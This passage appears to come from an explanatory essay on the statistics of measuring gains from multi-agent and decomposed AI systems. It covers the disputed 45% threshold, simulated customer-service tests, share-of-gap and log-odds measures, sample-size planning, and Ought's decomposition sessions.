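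Scoring the steps therefore showed signs of a modest benefit that the completion rate was too coarse to detect. The evidence is still weak, because a probability of 81% leaves nearly one chance in five that the models didn't help, and someone who gets further through a procedure may still never finish it.

### The disputed 45% threshold

When one worker already does well, extra workers have less to add. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, revised 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues looked for the point at which extra workers stop helping. They tested 260 configurations of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. The configurations combine nine models, six test sets and five arrangements, from a single agent to groups that work separately, discuss their work or follow a coordinator. They concluded that adding agents starts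 to lower the score once a single agent scores above about 45%.

If every task has a solution, a score of 45% leaves 55 points of room for improvement, so it isn't a ceiling in the strict sense. A ceiling also can't turn a gain into a loss, though it can make the gain disappear. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination overhead, since agents that share a fixed budget use part of it to message each other.

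Their averages for each test set show how much depends on the task.

| Test set | One agent | Group with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |
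| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% |

Single agents scored between 31.8% and 34.9% on three of the sets, but the coordinated groups gained 28 points on financial analysis, lost almost 7 on command-line tasks and stayed level on web research. Kim and colleagues point out that several agents can research different parts of a financial question at once, while each step of a Minecraft plan depends on the one before. With only six test sets, we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the single-agent score and how much from whether the task divides easily.

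The 45% figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts each configuration's score from features such as the model's general ability and the number of agents. Kim and colleagues put the features on a common scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. On this scale, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b,

where b is the single agent's score. The effect is zero when b is 0.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 45%.

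Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 is exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it. If the baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points, that range is about 19 points wide.

The 0.236 coefficient is also no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues correct for the number of coefficients they tested or allow for similarities between results from the same test set. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor after both corrections. But this shows only that groups tend to do better on tasks where one agent does better, not that the gain from adding agents shrinks on those tasks.

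The threshold also correctly predicted whether groups would gain or lose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test set tested. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, so the scores were uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. Both test sets had also contributed data to the regression.

A threshold of some kind is plausible for groups that discuss their answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows why with a simple model. In each round of discussion, a worker who is wrong switches to the right answer with probability a, and a worker who is right switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the workers start out right, that share changes by

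(1 − p)a − pb.

Discussion therefore helps only when p is below a/(a + b). If a is 18% and b is 22%, the threshold is 45%. If a is 30% and b is 10%, it is 75%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that a suitable ratio of a to b reproduces the 45% figure but does not measure that ratio. Nothing in the model implies that the threshold is the same for every task.

### Testing the threshold with simulated customers

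Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* A language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. Either one agent or a team of three built from the same model handled the request. One team member planned and talked to the customer, another used the company's database, and the third advised on company policy. The team could write four times as much as the single agent did in one of its longer conversations.

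Thirteen combinations of model and company passed basic checks that the team was working. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other. In two combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the team would do better. Instead, the team scored 19.3% to the single agent's 32.7% in the first, and 12.0% to 34.0% in the second. With no limit on how much it could write, the team matched the single agent in the second combination but wrote 5.5 times as much, and it was still 10 points behind in the first.

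Losses are also visible when a single agent scores near the ceiling. With the telephone company, a single agent using Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.3%, and the team scored 10.7%.

This is good evidence against relying on the 45% rule for a new kind of task, but weaker evidence against teams in general, because Yang and Shi tested only one team design and it had a serious fault. The planning agent couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out orders to change records exactly as written only 25% of the time, though the study plan had required 90%.

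The researchers also gave a single agent a similar routine of planning and reviewing each action. In the combination where the team scored 12.0%, this agent scored 36.0%, so the team's loss came from either dividing the work or hiding the tool definitions, not from the extra planning.

Yang and Shi couldn't determine whether the team's disadvantage grows with the single agent's ability, but they prove that the usual way of looking for such a trend is biased. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score (D − W), so bad luck that lowers the measured W also raises the measured gain. Suppose adding agents has the same effect everywhere and true baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 tasks per score, luck adds noise with a standard deviation of about 11.2 points. A line fitted to the gains will still fall by about 2.4 points for every 10-point rise in the measured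 baseline.

To avoid this bias, they predicted each team's gain from how well the same model did alone for the other two companies. Experimenters can also split the single worker's answers at random, using one half to measure the baseline and the other to calculate the gain.

### The share of the gap closed

A gain of 10 points means more when the headroom is 15 points than when it is 50. The share of the gap closed, (D − W)/(R − W), accounts for this.

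Although Bowman and colleagues tested help from a model and not decomposition, the calculation is the same with the assisted score as D:

- On QuALITY, the share is (76.8 − 48.6)/(93.5 − 48.6), or 0.63.
- On MMLU, it is (75.4 − 57.2)/(90.0 − 57.2), or 0.55.

The MMLU figure depends on R, the score experts would get, which nobody measured. With the test takers' scores unchanged, the share rises to 0.80 if experts would score 80% and falls to 0.48 if they would score 95%.

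Even with a measured R, the share can be very imprecise. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the standard error of the share s is approximately

√(σ_D² + (1 − s)²σ_W² + s²σ_R²) / (R − W),

where each σ is the standard error of one score. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points and the system closes half of the gap. With 45 points of headroom, the standard error of the share is about 0.05. With 5 points of headroom it is 0.49, so the 95% interval runs from below −0.4 to above 1.4. Such a result is compatible with the method doing harm and with it beating the experts.

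Bowman and colleagues' shares are more precise than that, because their study had plenty of headroom. If each participant average has the full error of a 100-question score, the interval for QuALITY runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. The interval for MMLU is wider, even with R fixed at 90%, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.55 means little.

Experimenters should therefore always report D, W and R alongside the share. If R is a guess, they can calculate the share for several plausible values. If the headroom is only a few points, they should leave the share out.

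### Comparing odds

Researchers can use log-odds to compare gains without R. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The second rise is smaller in percentage points, but it halves the worker's mistakes.

In EleutherAI's results on nested sums, writing out the steps raised GPT-3's accuracy by 51 percentage points on the simplest sums but by only 15 on sums with three levels of nesting. Much of this apparent decline in benefit may come from scores approaching zero, since the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 11 on the simplest sums, 15 with two levels and 10 with three.

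Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains are compressed near that limit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit therefore uses log-odds to combine results across studies. Even on this scale, the groups in the audit did worse on average than independent voters and baselines with the same budget.

However, compression doesn't explain the 45% threshold. In the middle of the range, equal gains in percentage points are also almost equal in log-odds. A rise from 35% to 45% adds 0.42, and one from 52% to 62% adds 0.41. Log-odds also rise whenever accuracy rises, so switching scales can't turn a loss, like the one on PlanCraft, into a gain.

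Log-odds also have weaknesses. They set the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, but blind guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, and faulty official answers can make 100% unattainable. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, and near those limits one more correct answer can change the log-odds a lot. They are most useful for checking whether an apparent change in a method's benefit still appears on a different scale.

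### How many answers an experiment needs

The number of answers an experiment needs depends on the two accuracies it compares. A common standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If all answers are independent, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

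| Change in accuracy | Factor by which the odds rise | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.5 | 384 |
| 90% to 95% | 2.1 | 431 |
| 95% to 96.6% | 1.5 | 2,460 |
| 2% to 4% | 2.0 | 1,137 |
| 2% to 3% | 1.5 | 3,818 |

Floors and ceilings make improvements harder to detect because gains shrink near the ends of the scale. If a method raises the odds of a correct answer by half at every level of difficulty, 384 answers per condition are enough to detect the gain in the middle of the range, but an experiment that starts at 2% needs ten times as many. A gain of a fixed size is easier to detect near the ends, because the answers vary less there. Detecting a rise of 5 points takes 431 answers per condition when it starts at 90%, but 1,560 when it starts at 50%.

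To find out whether better instructions would raise the relay's success rate from 10% to 20%, for example, researchers would need to run about 196 relays with each set of instructions. At 72 minutes per relay, that would take about 470 hours of work, nearly ten times what the volunteers put in.

The number of answers needed rises when several people answer the same questions. With four people per question and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, a requirement of 384 independent answers rises to about 730, or 182 questions for each person. Using the same questions in both conditions, with different workers, can reduce the number because differences between questions partly cancel out.

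### Planning for enough headroom

A pilot can reveal a floor or ceiling before the main experiment. With 50 independent answers per condition, a W of 50% and an R of 85% give an estimated headroom of 35 points (95% interval about 18 to 52). This estimate is too imprecise for calculating the share of the gap closed, but it does show that the task has room for improvement. The pilot should also include the decomposed system, because W and R don't measure whether the group will have time to finish.

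Pilots can miss other kinds of variation. Yang and Shi used early runs to estimate how much results vary between tasks, and calculated that a full set of 18 combinations of model and company would have a 94% chance of detecting a fairly steep trend. They ended up with 12 usable combinations, and the results varied far more than the choice of tasks could explain. Their calculation had not included differences between the combinations. Similarly, a pilot on one type of question gives little information about how a method's benefit will vary across other types.

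Experimenters who don't know where one worker starts to fail can test several levels of difficulty. Suppose questions take two, four, six or eight steps, and one worker scores 96%, 80%, 45% and 8%, while a decomposed system scores 97%, 88%, 68% and 12%. The six-step questions show a gain of 23 points, but an experiment with only the shortest or longest questions would find a gain of 1 or 4 points. The levels should depend on something fixed in advance, such as the number of steps, because sorting questions by which ones workers missed would bring back the effects of luck. The experimenters should also choose the main level before they see the gains, or report all levels together, because otherwise they may pick the level where the system was luckiest.

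Partial credit makes improvement easier to detect when a task requires several successes in a row. If novices complete each of five independent steps 60% of the time, they complete all five 8% of the time. Raising each step to 65% raises full completion to 12%. An experiment that counts only full completion needs about 930 people per condition to detect this improvement. One that scores every step needs about 290, if everyone can attempt each step even after failing an earlier one. But a group can collect many points for easy steps and never produce an answer, so the experimenters should choose the scoring in advance and report full completion too.

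Researchers can also set a minimum headroom before they collect the main data. To calculate it, they divide the smallest gain the experiment can reliably detect by the smallest share of the gap they care about closing. With about 400 answers per condition and a W near 50%, the smallest detectable gain is about 10 points, so they need at least 30 points of headroom to detect a method that closes a third of the gap. With only 15 points, they could detect a method only if it closed at least two-thirds of the gap, so they should find another task or collect more answers.

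Sometimes the task is suitable but the group runs out of time. Around the time of the relay, Ought held seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people divided up questions, mostly reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions, people had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups solved only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and favoured limiting how many characters they could read and write instead.

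Ought also gave some participants, whom it called oracles, full background information and as much time as they needed. The oracles answered the subquestions that were least useful for testing whether decomposition works, such as those that a group could clearly answer by dividing them further. The other participants could then spend the session on the parts where the outcome was in doubt.

This makes better use of a short session, but it changes what D measures. A correct answer now shows that bounded workers could solve the problem if other bounded workers could answer the subquestions that the helpers answered. The experimenters can test that assumption by giving a random sample of those subquestions to bounded workers. They also need to keep the helpers from giving away the solution, because a helper who knows the whole problem can put more into an answer than the subquestion asked for.
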